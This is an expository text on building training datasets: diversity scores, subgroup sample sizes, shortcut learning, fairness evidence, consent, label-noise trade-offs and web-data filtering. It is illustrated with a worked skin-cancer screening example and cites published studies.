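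The Vendi Score responds to obvious changes in diversity. In a test of *emb-diversity* (2026), a measuring tool, the developers started with 1,000 lines of news and added other kinds of text in steps, keeping the total at 1,000 lines. The score rose at every step.

The score can also fall when items move apart. In *Measuring Diversity*, Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024) placed three points on a circle and moved one further from both of the others, which lowered the score from 1.941 to 1.916. The score fell because the point was moving towards the position opposite another point, and the similarity function they used treats opposite points as lying in the same direction. They proposed that a measure should rise when items move apart, give a duplicate a lower value than any new item, and never jump after a tiny change. No existing measure they examined meets all three conditions. They constructed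 two that do, but both take too long to compute for practical use.

The average distance between items is a common alternative, but it gives high scores to data clustered at the extremes. On a skin-tone scale from 0 to 1, a large dataset with half its patients at each end has an average distance of 0.5, while one that covers the whole scale evenly has 0.33.

For small groups, a variant of the Vendi Score works better. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) introduces a setting, $q$, that changes how much rare items count:

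$$\text{VS}_q = \left(\sum_i \lambda_i^q\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

Low values of $q$ give rare items more weight. With $q = 0.1$ and similarity based on skin-tone group, the archive scores 2.63, and losing group C would reduce the score to 1.87. That drop is a much clearer warning than a fall from 1.36 to 1.29.

### How many examples a group needs

A group can raise every one of these scores and still have too few examples to test the model on it. With the archive's 20 cancers from group C, a measured sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. A smaller margin requires many more cancers.

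| Margin of error at 90% sensitivity | Cancers needed in the group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 35 |
| 5 points | 139 |
| 3 points | 385 |
| 1 point | 3,458 |

Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many cancers. The practical danger of a small group is false reassurance. A model with a true detection rate of only 80% in group C would still find at least 90% of the cancers in a sample of 20 about one time in five. With a sample of 139 cancers, that would happen less than one time in 500.

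Training has no equally simple formula, but builders can train on a quarter, a half and then all of a group's examples and check whether results for that group keep improving. If they do, more examples will probably help.

### Diversity scores and chest X-rays

Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, examined whether training sets with higher diversity scores produce better models. They used PadChest, a collection of chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital with two scanners, one from Philips and one from Imaging Dynamics. After removing unsuitable images, they held back a fifth of the remaining 108,076 for testing. They trained models to recognise a collapsed lung, using either all the other images or only those from one sex or one scanner.

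| Training set | X-rays | Collapsed lungs | Vendi Score | Distance from test images | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86,460 | 306 | 5.24 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Women only | 42,823 | 110 | 5.19 | 2.81 | 0.76 |
| Men only | 43,625 | 196 | 5.07 | 2.86 | 0.81 |
| Philips only | 43,047 | 270 | 6.07 | 9.82 | 0.65 |
| Imaging Dynamics only | 43,413 | 36 | 3.96 | 13.17 | 0.55 |

The Vendi Scores here use image features from a neural network and rank the Philips images as the most varied, but the model trained on those images came fourth. Of the scores that need no reference data, none based on the images or the patients' details had a correlation with AUC above 0.4. The score for variety of meaning in the radiologists' reports had a correlation of 0.8, but its values for the five training sets were the same to two decimal places.

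The Fréchet inception distance (fifth column) tracked AUC better. It compares the training images with the test images, so it measures how well the data matches a target instead of how varied it is. Five training sets are too few to establish which scores are useful, and the sets also differed greatly in their number of collapsed lungs. Even so, the set with the highest Vendi Score would have been a poor choice.

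Sourget and colleagues also asked a radiology resident what makes a collection of chest X-rays diverse. The resident named the scanner first, because manufacturers process images differently, and didn't initially mention patients' demographics. This was one person's opinion, but it suggests that someone building a dataset should want images from both scanners.

Including images from both scanners caused a new problem. In the training data, collapsed lungs were more than seven times as common in the Philips images as in the Imaging Dynamics images. The test set had only three Imaging Dynamics images of collapsed lungs, and the model trained on both scanners' images gave all three a low probability of collapse. The model trained only on Philips images did better on them. Sourget and colleagues concluded that the model trained on both had learnt a shortcut, using the scanner as a clue to the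 disease. Three images are weak evidence, but the thousands of healthy images also separated clearly by scanner.

The AUCs support the same conclusion. The model trained on everything scored 0.80 overall, but only 0.64 on Philips images and 0.53 on Imaging Dynamics images, so much of its overall score must have come from comparisons between images from different scanners. A program that ignored the lungs and ranked every Philips image above every Imaging Dynamics image would score 0.73 on this test set. This shortcut also makes the table harder to interpret, because a model trained on one scanner can't learn it and so lacks the advantage it gives on this test.

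The family-doctor service could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the hospital's dataset has 10,000 pictures, 20% of them showing cancer, and the service adds 10,000 phone pictures from its own practices, 2% of them showing cancer. The dataset would gain new cameras and the missing ordinary moles. But a program that ranked every hospital picture above every phone picture would have an AUC of 0.73 on the combined dataset without using any information about the lesions. Among the service's own patients, where every picture comes from a phone, it would do no better than chance.

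Builders can detect such a shortcut by calculating the AUC separately for each device. They can make it less likely by weighting the training examples so that every device has the same cancer rate, and then correcting the model's outputs for prevalence.

### Whether missing groups get worse results

The best-known evidence of unequal performance is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Because the study tested finished products, it could not show how much of this gap was due to the training data.

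Unequal results remain common. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) introduced FHIBE, the Sony AI test set that Hutiri and Hoag's datasheet describes. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Xiang and colleagues used it to test models on eight specialised tasks, such as detecting faces and estimating body position, and also tested general-purpose models that answer questions about images. They confirmed several known biases and found new ones, including worse performance on older people and strong stereotypes linked to pronouns and ancestry.

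FHIBE is deliberately unlike most image collections. About 45% of its images come from Africa and 6% from North America, compared with about 3% and 48% for COCO, an older, widely used dataset. This helps researchers test models on people whom other datasets neglect, but FHIBE can't support precise claims about every combination of traits. Dividing it by age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups with a median of nine images. Since the main participants supplied about six images each on average, nine images may show only two people.

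Finding out whether the training data causes such gaps takes a controlled experiment. In *Biased Heritage*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2025) made 66 training sets with different mixes of gender or race from a large set of faces labelled with emotions, and repeated the process three times. In some sets, one group was rare or common throughout. In others, its share depended on the emotion. For example, women might be rare among the angry faces and common among the sad ones.

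Links between group and emotion did more damage than overall imbalance. The researchers measured these links with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one:

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2/n}{\min(g-1,\;c-1)}}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $g$ the number of groups and $c$ the number of classes. The statistic $\chi^2$ measures how far the counts depart from what they would be if group and class were unrelated. Every measure of unfairness in the trained models had a correlation above 0.5 with Cramér's V, but almost none with overall imbalance. When the researchers looked only at the sets without emotion-specific patterns, overall imbalance did matter on most measures. A program had guessed each person's gender and race, so the group labels contained some errors.

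A group missing from the training data doesn't always get worse results. On the women's chest X-rays, the model trained only on men had an AUC of 0.81, while the model trained only on women had 0.77. The men's training set had more collapsed lungs, which may explain the difference. The resident said that sex affects how common a disease is, not how it looks on an X-ray. Leaving out a group is more dangerous when that group looks different in a way that matters to the task. Skin tone changes how a lesion appears in a photograph, so the service shouldn't expect a model trained on group A to work equally well on group C.

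These findings affect how builders should fill gaps. Suppose the service added 119 cancers from group C, to reach 139, but no benign lesions. Cancer would then appear in 63% of group C's photographs, compared with 20% for A and B. Cramér's V between group and diagnosis would rise from 0 to 0.16, and the model could learn to treat darker or lighter skin as a sign of cancer. Adding 476 benign lesions from group C as well would keep its cancer rate at 20%.

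### Consent, pay and cost

Filling these gaps means collecting more data from people whom datasets have neglected. Xiang and colleagues argue that these people should know what their images are for and be able to withdraw their consent. They compared FHIBE with 27 earlier datasets and found mention of obtaining consent for only four. People in FHIBE can withdraw at any time and keep their payment, and Sony AI has committed to replacing withdrawn images as far as possible. But scores from different years may not be strictly comparable if the images have changed.

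Medical researchers often work under different rules. *FairGen* (2026), which generates medical images to make datasets more equal, relied on existing public collections. For one source of patient data, ethics boards had waived individual consent because the records no longer identified anyone and the research didn't affect care. Supporters of such waivers can also argue that tracing every past patient is impractical, and that requiring consent would make the dataset less representative because patients who agree may differ from those who refuse.

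Removing names may not make an image anonymous, which weakens this argument. Xiang and colleagues warn that tattoos and birthmarks can identify people even when their faces are blurred, and photographs of skin show many such marks. The service's doctors can ask new patients for consent when taking the picture. The service would need ethical and legal approval to use the hospital's old photographs, and it should limit who can see them.

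People who supply data may receive little or nothing for it. FHIBE's makers required their contractors to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment to people in the images was 12 times that. Generous pay avoids underpayment, but somebody who badly needs the money may not feel free to refuse. The right to withdraw without repaying anything partly addresses this problem. The contractors also reported their own minimum rates, and Zhao, Andrews and colleagues warn that using contractors makes it harder to know how a dataset's makers recruited people.

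Payment doesn't guarantee that people benefit from the result, either. If the service collects photographs from group C only to document that its model works badly for them, those patients take on a privacy risk for little benefit. Before collecting the photographs, the service should decide what it will do if the model performs poorly for group C.

FHIBE took three years to make, according to Sony AI's *The FHIBE Team* (2025), and Nature Asia reports that its makers found the work challenging and expensive. Most organisations probably couldn't afford to do the same, but a public test set spreads the cost over everyone who uses it. Xiang and colleagues say that developers without such a test set may use ethically doubtful data or not check for bias at all.

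But a public set of faces and bodies won't help the family-doctor service find skin cancers. The service would need about 119,000 photographs from its own practices to collect 119 more cancers from group C, so partnering with a hospital that treats many group C patients would be far cheaper. How much of a limited budget to spend on each group is a separate decision.

### Synthetic examples

Generated images could reduce the need to recruit people. Supporters value the control they give. A builder could change the skin tone in a picture while keeping the lesion the same, and see whether the model's answer changes. FHIBE used an image generator for a narrower purpose, to paint over bystanders and details such as licence plates. It checked each result by hand and tested whether the changes made the images less useful for evaluating models.

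Zhao, Andrews and colleagues warn that generated data can differ from real data in important ways. A program may darken the skin around a lesion convincingly but fail to show how the cancer itself would look on darker skin. Generated images also raise the question of consent, because the generator learns from pictures of real people. Fitzpatrick17k, one of the datasets used in *FairGen*, combines skin images from several public sources, and no single ethics approval covers the whole collection.

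If the service generated images of 119 cancers for group C, the count would reach 139, but the margin of error would still be 13 points because only 20 would come from patients. Builders can try generated images in training and keep them if the model improves on real photographs from group C. They still need more real cancers from the group in the test set to show that improvement reliably.

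## Choosing when the four qualities conflict

Collecting more examples of cancer from group C would use money that the family-doctor service could spend on phone pictures of ordinary moles or on second opinions about doubtful labels. More money wouldn't resolve every conflict, because one sample can't both match the patients' proportions and have equal groups. The statement of use settles most of these conflicts because it records whether results matter on average or for each group, and how serious each kind of error is.

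### Reflection against coverage

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard measured this conflict using 2018 census survey records of 195,665 working Californians. They predicted each person's income from nine traits, including age, education, working hours, sex and race. They ran the experiment five times, each time holding back a different fifth of the records for testing.

Three methods were used to draw samples of 31,306 from the 156,532 training records. Proportional sampling divided people into 54 groups by sex, race and age band, and drew from each in proportion to its size. Density sampling made people with few similar neighbours in the data more likely to be selected. The third method, a determinantal point process, scores whole sets of people and favours sets whose members differ from one another in many ways.

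| Training data | Error | Disparity |
|---|---|---|
| All 156,532 records | 0.7912 | 0.2286 |
| Proportional sample (reflection) | 0.7915 | 0.2401 |
| Density sample (coverage) | 0.8321 | 0.1637 |
| Determinantal sample (coverage) | 0.7989 | 0.2144 |

Error is the average squared gap between predicted and actual income on a logarithmic scale. Disparity is the largest gap, at any income level, between the share of a group with predicted incomes below that level and the same share for people overall. The groups compared are White people, who made up 62.2% of the Californian data, and Native Americans, who made up 0.9%. The density sample cut the disparity by about a third and raised the error by 5%.

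A lower disparity doesn't necessarily mean the model's mistakes are fairer. A model that predicted every income perfectly would still show a disparity if the groups' real incomes differed, and one that predicted the same income for everybody would show none. A second version of the experiment, in which the model predicted only whether a person earned more than $50,000, gives better evidence. Among people who did, the gap between the two groups in the share correctly identified was 32 percentage points with the proportional sample and 25 with the density sample. Accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.6%. Even this gap could shrink because predictions got worse for White people instead of better for Native Americans.

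The determinantal sample had the most even mix of races, but its disparity was only slightly lower than the proportional sample's, and the difference could be due to chance. A high diversity score therefore didn't guarantee more equal predictions.

The income model was a linear regression, which adds up a fixed contribution from each trait. An extra hour of work a week changes its prediction by the same amount for every group, even if the true effect differs between groups. Because all groups share the same contributions, making predictions more accurate for one group often makes them less accurate for another, and the sample's proportions determine which group loses accuracy. A more flexible model could learn a different pattern for each group if it had enough examples, so the conflict might be milder.

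The choice also depends on where people will use the model. When Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard applied the Californian models to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the density sample gave smaller errors in 41 of those 50. Proportional data suits a model that will stay with one stable population and be judged on its average error, while coverage suits one that will be used elsewhere or must meet a minimum standard in every group. The family-doctor service requires the model to find 85% of cancers in each group, so it should train on data chosen for coverage and use reweighting to calculate its overall results.

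### Dividing a budget between groups

A builder who can choose whom to photograph has to decide how many examples to buy from each group. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, modelled a group's error as

$$\text{error}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples from group $g$ and $n$ is the number from all groups. The first term shrinks as the group's own examples accumulate, and the second shrinks with examples from anybody. The last term, $\delta_g$, is error that no amount of data removes. The exponents $p$ and $q$ set how quickly more data helps.

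The average error is lowest when one more photograph from any group would reduce it by the same amount. If $\gamma_g$ is the group's share of the population, its best share of the training data is

$$\alpha_g = \frac{(\gamma_g\sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}}{\sum_h (\gamma_h\sigma_h^2)^{1/(p+1)}}$$

The table applies this formula to the service's patients, assuming that $\sigma_g$ is the same for all three groups.

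| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Best share of training data if $p = 1$ | 59% | 26% | 15% |
| Best share if $p = 0.5$ | 67% | 22% | 11% |
| Best share if $p = 0.2$ | 74% | 18% | 7% |

Even a builder who cares only about the average patient should give group C more than its 5%. An extra photograph from group C helps fewer patients, but it helps each of them more because the dataset has few photographs from that group. If the groups are equally hard to learn, a builder who wants the lowest error in the worst-served group should give each group a third of the photographs.

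Rolf and colleagues tested their ideas on five datasets, including the ISIC skin images, which they divided into patients aged 55 and over and younger patients. With the size of the training set fixed, the overall error rose sharply when older patients supplied less than 20% of it. Over a wide middle range of shares, the overall error hardly changed, although each group's error changed considerably. Builders may therefore be able to lower the error for a group with worse results without raising the overall error much.

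The fitted formula also suggests that adding data can reduce error only slowly. For the older patients, $p$ was about 0.20 and the other terms were close to zero, so halving their error would take about 32 times as many photographs of them. Rolf and colleagues warn against relying on the exact fitted values, because quite different values can fit the same results.

They also used a pilot of 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy books to plan a larger collection. They fitted the formula to the pilot and chose the mix predicted to give the lowest error in the worse-served genre. On average, this mix gave a lower error in that genre than proportional or equal shares did, without raising the overall error. But over ten repeats, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 4% when the new collection was as large as the pilot, and from almost nothing to 82% when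 it was eight times larger. A pilot can indicate which group needs more data, but builders shouldn't rely on it to set the proportions of a much larger collection.

The allocation formula assumes that examples from every group take equal effort to collect, but for the service the effort differs greatly between groups. To get the test set's 139 group C cancers at random, its doctors would need about 139,000 photographs, or about 290 eight-hour days at one minute each. If the archive's 20 are usable, the service needs only 119 more, and finding them through a partner hospital would take less than half as long, even at a full day's work for each. All 139 would have to be new if the service used the archive's 20 for training or accepted only phone pictures, not those from the hospital's camera.

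### When equal groups help

Builders who can't collect more data can balance the data they have. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared ways of doing this on four benchmarks. In one of them, CelebA, a model has to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. The training data has 22,880 photographs of blond women and 1,387 of blond men, so a model can use gender as a shortcut for predicting hair colour. The researchers treated each combination of hair colour and gender as a group and measured accuracy on the group where the model did worst.

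| Method | Worst group, CelebA | Worst group, average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 73.5% |
| Discard examples until classes are equal | 79.9% | 69.6% |
| Discard examples until groups are equal | 85.6% | 78.8% |
| Sample all groups equally often | 84.3% | 78.4% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO keeps all the data and gives more weight during training to whichever groups have the highest error. Discarding pictures until the groups were equal in size did nearly as well on CelebA, although it kept only 5,548 of the 162,770 pictures (3.4%). Group DRO was clearly better on one benchmark, MultiNLI, where the misleading clue appears in few examples. Idrissi and colleagues think that losing data to balancing did more harm there than removing the clue did good.

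All the methods needed group labels in the validation data, which the researchers used to choose settings. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points. The service should therefore record skin tone for its validation photographs even if it can't do so for all its training data.

Later work supports group balancing but shows that the method matters. In last-layer retraining, as in the two-stage approach to class balancing, builders retrain only a network's final layer, but they use data held back from the first stage. Researchers had found that this helped small groups even when the held-back data seemed as unbalanced as the original training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that the gains came mainly from better group balance during retraining. Their experiments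 didn't support their first explanation, which was the way networks compress each class, and the gains disappeared when the balance was the same as in the original training. A small, balanced set of held-back photographs may therefore achieve much of what balancing the whole training set would.

Balancing may also work when nobody has recorded the groups. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes a way to guess which examples belong to small groups. Giving those examples more weight raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, while accuracy on the larger groups fell by one or two points. The paper doesn't compare the method with other published methods under the same conditions.

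LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, studied class balancing, which builders sometimes use when they don't know the groups. On two benchmarks, repeating or upweighting the rare class lowered worst-group accuracy over long training runs until it was no better than without balancing. They think the models memorised the few examples they saw most often. Discarding examples from the larger class avoided this but did harm when that class contained a small group of its own. If the service discarded 6,000 of the archive's 8,000 benign lesions to balance the classes, group C would keep only about 20 of its 80.

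*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data lowers worst-group error for a simple linear classifier when extreme examples are common. A larger group usually contains more extreme examples, which can shift the boundary between classes in a way that hurts the smaller group.

This doesn't mean the service should cut its archive down to equal groups. The smallest of its six combinations of skin tone and diagnosis is group C cancers, with 20 photographs, so equalising all six would leave 120 photographs out of 10,000. The benchmarks also contain a shortcut that balancing removes, but the archive's cancer rate is the same in every skin tone group, so skin tone alone doesn't predict cancer.

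Sometimes a group's share of the training data barely matters. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) retrained models on datasets of a fixed size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not its retraining data included any. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its retraining data included none from that source.

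Their explanation concerns how a model represents each image internally, as a list of numbers. If two groups' images with the same diagnosis get similar lists, what the model learns from one group carries over to the other. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference, over all possible sets of such lists, between the groups' chances of falling in the set. If builders retrain only the last layer, changing the groups' shares can change a group's accuracy by at most

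$$2\varepsilon + |\text{change in overall accuracy}|$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and no change in overall accuracy, the limit is four percentage points. In the experiments, groups that the model represented more differently were more sensitive to their share of the data. Neither a group's rarity in the original training data nor poor initial performance reliably predicted this sensitivity.

The service could use this test to decide whether to spend more of its budget on skin tone or the type of phone. The test tends to overstate the difference between groups when a group is small, so a result from 20 cancers would be doubtful. Alloula and colleagues also warn that broad groupings can hide differences within them, and that people could misuse the findings as an excuse not to collect data from marginalised groups.

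### More items or cleaner labels

Suppose the service can pay for 3,000 readings by doctors. It could have 3,000 photographs labelled once each, or 1,000 labelled three times each, with the majority deciding. If each reader is wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 0.028$$

The choice is between 3,000 labels with about 300 errors and 1,000 labels with about 28.

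For training, the larger set is usually better if the errors are random. When a share $e$ of labels has flipped at random, the apparent difference between the classes shrinks to $1-2e$ times its true size. As a rough rule, $n$ such labels are worth about $n(1-2e)^2$ perfect ones. The 3,000 single readings are worth 1,920 perfect labels, and the 1,000 majority labels 891. Three readings of a photograph cost three times as much as one, but by this rule they can never make it more than 2.25 times as informative, however poor the readers are.

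That calculation leaves out the cost of the photographs. If a photograph costs more than about four readings, it is better to buy fewer and have each read three times. One reading is enough for an ordinary mole that a doctor has already photographed, but a group C cancer that took a day to find is worth reading several times.

Voting helps less if readers make the same mistakes. If every reader mislabels the same 5% of lesions, and independent errors bring each reader's total error rate to 10%, the majority vote of three readers is still wrong 5.8% of the time. A laboratory result would help more with those shared mistakes than additional readers would.

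A test set needs cleaner labels than a training set. For example, 3,000 labels could cover 3,000 test examples once, or 1,000 examples three times with the majority label kept. If there are two classes and each label has an independent 90% chance of being correct, a model that is right 95% of the time would score about 86% on the larger set and 92.5% on the smaller one. The smaller set has a slightly wider margin of error, 1.6 points instead of 1.2, but its score is much closer to the model's true accuracy.

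Recalibration needs even cleaner labels, because benign lesions labelled "cancer" limit how low a calibrated model's probabilities can go. The minimum would be 10% with single readings and 2.8% with majority labels, both above the family doctors' 1% cut-off. The service therefore needs laboratory results or expert follow-up for the photographs it uses to recalibrate the model, even if it trains the model on cheaper labels.

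Whether to buy many weak labels or fewer good ones also depends on the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) tested five yes-or-no language tasks, pricing a good label at $1 and a weak one at 10 cents. Buying only weak labels worked best with $64 or less, a mixture worked best between $256 and $1,024, and buying only good labels worked best above that. Once a model has plenty of examples, a few more add little, but it still learns consistent errors in the labels. The dollar thresholds apply only to those tasks and prices.

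Builders can vary the number of readings per item. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) simulated ten labellers with a budget of 15,000 labels. With five votes per item, the budget covered 3,000 items with an error rate of 0.86%. The paper's method, which stops collecting votes on an item once confidence in the answer is high enough, labelled about 23% to 50% more items on the same budget, depending on the test. The service could similarly request a second reading only when the first reader is unsure or the model's prediction differs from the reader's answer.

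### Clean data against hard data

Dataset builders may want difficult examples because a good model learns little from easy ones, and easy ones don't show which of two good models is better. The team behind WinoGrande, a set of language puzzles, had many similar and easy examples, so it wrote an automatic filter to remove them. Bhagavatula, one of the dataset's creators, told Orr and Crawford that the filter made the dataset more challenging but lowered its quality. The filter selected hard examples, and "noisy examples tend to be hard, because they are noise". For instance, if a puzzle's official answer is wrong, a model that understands the puzzle will appear to fail.

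Suppose 200 of 10,000 photographs have wrong labels, and a model's predictions differ from 90% of the wrong labels and 10% of the correct ones. Keeping only the photographs where the prediction and label differ would leave 180 wrong labels and 980 correct ones, raising the share of wrong labels from 2% to almost 16%. Deleting those photographs instead would remove most of the errors, but also 980 of the most instructive photographs. Filters for web text can also remove useful examples when they score unfamiliar language as poor writing.

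A creator of SQuAD 2.0, a set of reading-comprehension questions, told Orr and Crawford that builders need the discipline to make a dataset both clean and challenging. In the example, builders could do this by having people check the 1,160 disagreements, which takes about an eighth of the work of checking everything. They could then correct the 180 errors and keep the 980 hard cases.

The number of hard cases a test set should include depends on what the score is for. A test made only of hard photographs can show which of two strong models is better, but it can't be used to predict how often either will be wrong in a clinic, where most lesions are easier to classify. To predict its results, the service needs a test set that hasn't been filtered by difficulty. It could keep a separate set of hard cases for comparing models.

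### Whether a better model or more data removes the conflicts

These conflicts might be limited to weak models and small datasets. With enough examples of every group, a sufficiently flexible model could learn each group's pattern separately, and the groups' proportions would hardly matter. There is some evidence for this. Alloula and colleagues found that balancing the retraining data by gender or race made little difference to two general-purpose radiology models, each already trained on more than a million images.

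But balancing by imaging procedure or by the angle of the X-ray still raised average accuracy across those groups by two or three percentage points, so the larger models had reduced only some of the conflicts. LaBonte and colleagues likewise found that larger pretrained models generally did better on the worst group, but only when the builders had also balanced the classes suitably.

More data doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In the census experiment, training on five times as many people reduced the disparity only from 0.2401 to 0.2286, a difference that chance could explain. The experiment used a linear regression, which gains little from the extra records, so it is weak evidence about flexible models. Rolf and colleagues provide a stronger example with a neural network trained on 16,965 skin images, of which 7,401 came from a single study that contained only benign lesions. Leaving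 that study out raised the AUC on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905.

CelebA is less clear evidence against collecting more data. Discarding 97% of the pictures improved results for the worst-performing group, but group DRO did at least as well with all of them. The extra pictures did no harm when the training method kept the largest groups from dominating.

The objection does not hold for testing. The margin of error for group C depends mainly on how many of its cancers are in the test set, and a better model narrows it only slightly. Even if a model found all 20 of the archive's group C cancers, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would extend down to 84%. The service would still have to choose between paying for more group C cancer cases and paying for something else.

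### An order of decisions

For the family-doctor service, the order follows from the harm of a missed cancer and the minimum standard for each group:

1. Build the test data first, because nobody can judge the other choices without it. The service needs one set in its patients' natural proportions, to predict referrals, and extra cancers from the smaller groups, to check the 85% minimum.
2. Get the most reliable labels for those photographs, using laboratory results where they exist and several readers where they don't.
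3. Fill gaps that no weighting can repair, starting with phone pictures and ordinary moles.
4. Train on everything suitable, then compare that model with one that gives the smaller groups more weight. Choose between them by their results in each group on separate validation photographs.
5. Spend what remains on whichever group is furthest below the minimum. If its results are still improving as the training data grows, buy more examples. If they have stopped improving, check its labels and picture quality.
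6. Correct the predicted probabilities for the service's 2% prevalence and recalibrate them on reliably labelled photographs in natural proportions. Then run the final test. If the model still finds too few cancers in group C, don't use it for those patients.

Suppose a town council wants to know how much household rubbish people could recycle. A model will sort photographs of rubbish into "recyclable" and "other", and the council will use only the town-wide total, to decide how many lorries to buy. Representativeness matters most here, so the council should photograph a random sample of households throughout the year. It has little reason to seek out a district that produces 1% of the town's rubbish, because even if the model misclassified everything from that district, the total would change by at most 1% of the town's rubbish.

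The council can also tolerate more label noise, and can reasonably buy 3,000 single readings for training. It does need a few hundred carefully labelled photographs to measure the model's errors. If 40% of the rubbish is recyclable and the model gets 10% of each kind wrong, it will report 42%. Knowing those error rates, the council can recover the true figure:

$$\frac{0.42 - 0.10}{1 - 0.10 - 0.10} = 0.40$$

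If the council later wanted to fine households for putting recyclable rubbish in the wrong bin, this correction would no longer be enough, because it can fix a total but can't be used to identify the households the model has misclassified. The council would need cleaner labels and separate tests for each district and type of housing.

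## Training data for general-purpose models

The town council has one question about one town's rubbish, while a general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, may have hundreds of millions of users who want help with essays, software, medical worries and much else. Its builders can't write one statement of use that covers all of this, so they have no single purpose to judge the data against.

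General-purpose models also have no agreed target population. The data could reflect what is on the web, what current users type, or how people around the world speak and write, and each would need a different dataset. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) report in *FineWeb2* that about 40% of documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, met a standard threshold for English. A dataset with that share of English would reflect the archive but not the world's population, most of whom don't speak English.

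The data is also too large for people to inspect. FineWeb2, the dataset they built from the other 60%, has 5 billion documents, and spending one second on each would take a person 158 years. Qian and colleagues interviewed practitioners at Google, who had no shared definition of data quality. One said of the subsets that different teams add to the training data, "nobody really reviews it because you can't." Builders therefore leave most of these decisions to quality filters, the automatic rules or models that select documents or images for a training set.

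The four qualities mean something slightly different here. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word, so the labels are the words of the text itself. Having clean labels therefore means having correct, readable text in the language the builders think it is in. There are no classes to balance, so the nearest equivalent is the mix of languages, subjects and kinds of writing.

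### From web pages to training text

The table shows what each step of a typical web-data pipeline can do to the four qualities.

| Step | Possible gain | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Language detection | Cleaner labels: less text in the wrong language | Coverage of dialects and rare languages |
| Deduplication | More variety for the same amount of text | Reflection of how often people meet each text |
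| Fixed rules | Cleaner labels: less spam and gibberish | Coverage of informal or unusual writing |
| Learned quality scores | Cleaner labels and better benchmark results | Coverage and population diversity |
| Mixing of sources | Balance and coverage | Reflection; errors in small sources count for more |

A program first guesses the language of each page. Pages in a language the program doesn't cover are either lost or labeled as another language. FineWeb2 therefore uses a program that covers 1,880 languages instead of one that covers 176, even though the wider program gave slightly worse results for languages with little data.

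Low prevalence causes the same problem for rare languages as for the family doctors' cancer warnings. Suppose one page in 10,000 is in a rare language, and the program finds 99% of those pages but also assigns 0.1% of all other pages to that language. Out of a million pages, it would find 99 in the rare language and wrongly add about 1,000, so 91% of the pages it collected would be in other languages. Penedo and colleagues report that contamination sometimes exceeds 90%. In the worst-affected languages, they mostly kept only documents containing words that are common in that language and uncommon in others.

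A stricter confidence threshold gives cleaner text but less of it. FineWeb2 sets a threshold for each language at one standard deviation below the median confidence score, and always between 0.3 and 0.9. For Swahili, a threshold of about 0.3 worked best, though it still removed almost 65% of the documents.

Deduplication groups near-copies and keeps one from each group, so a text that appeared on a thousand sites counts as much as one that appeared once. Penedo and colleagues found that their later filtering rules removed an above-average share of the documents with no copies and of those with the most copies. They compared removal rates across documents with different numbers of copies, used the rates as a rough guide to quality, and repeated the documents that ranked best up to ten times. This improved the models again.

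Fixed rules remove pages with too few common words, too much repetition or too few lines ending in punctuation. Rules tuned to English can damage data in other languages, since words are shorter on average in Chinese and longer in German. FineWeb2 trained 207 small models on nine languages to find the best way to adapt the rules, and filtering improved the results in all nine. The punctuation rule can still remove poems, song lyrics and chat, which often break lines without punctuation.

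Learned scores come next in many pipelines. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes two kinds. One asks an existing language model to rate each document against a written definition of quality. The other uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a small language model:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

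where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th of $N$ words. If every word has a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. If one word in ten is dialect and has a probability of 1 in 5,000, the perplexity rises to 79, although nothing is wrong with the writing. A filter with a limit of 60 would remove it.

Finally, builders decide how much to take from each source. For *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the web. Seven languages, including Hindi and Swahili, together supplied 0.8% of the pairs. Raising each of the seven to 1% improved results in those languages and slightly lowered them in the others. Maori had started at about 0.001%, so raising it to 1% made each Maori example, including any with mistakes, count roughly a thousand times more.

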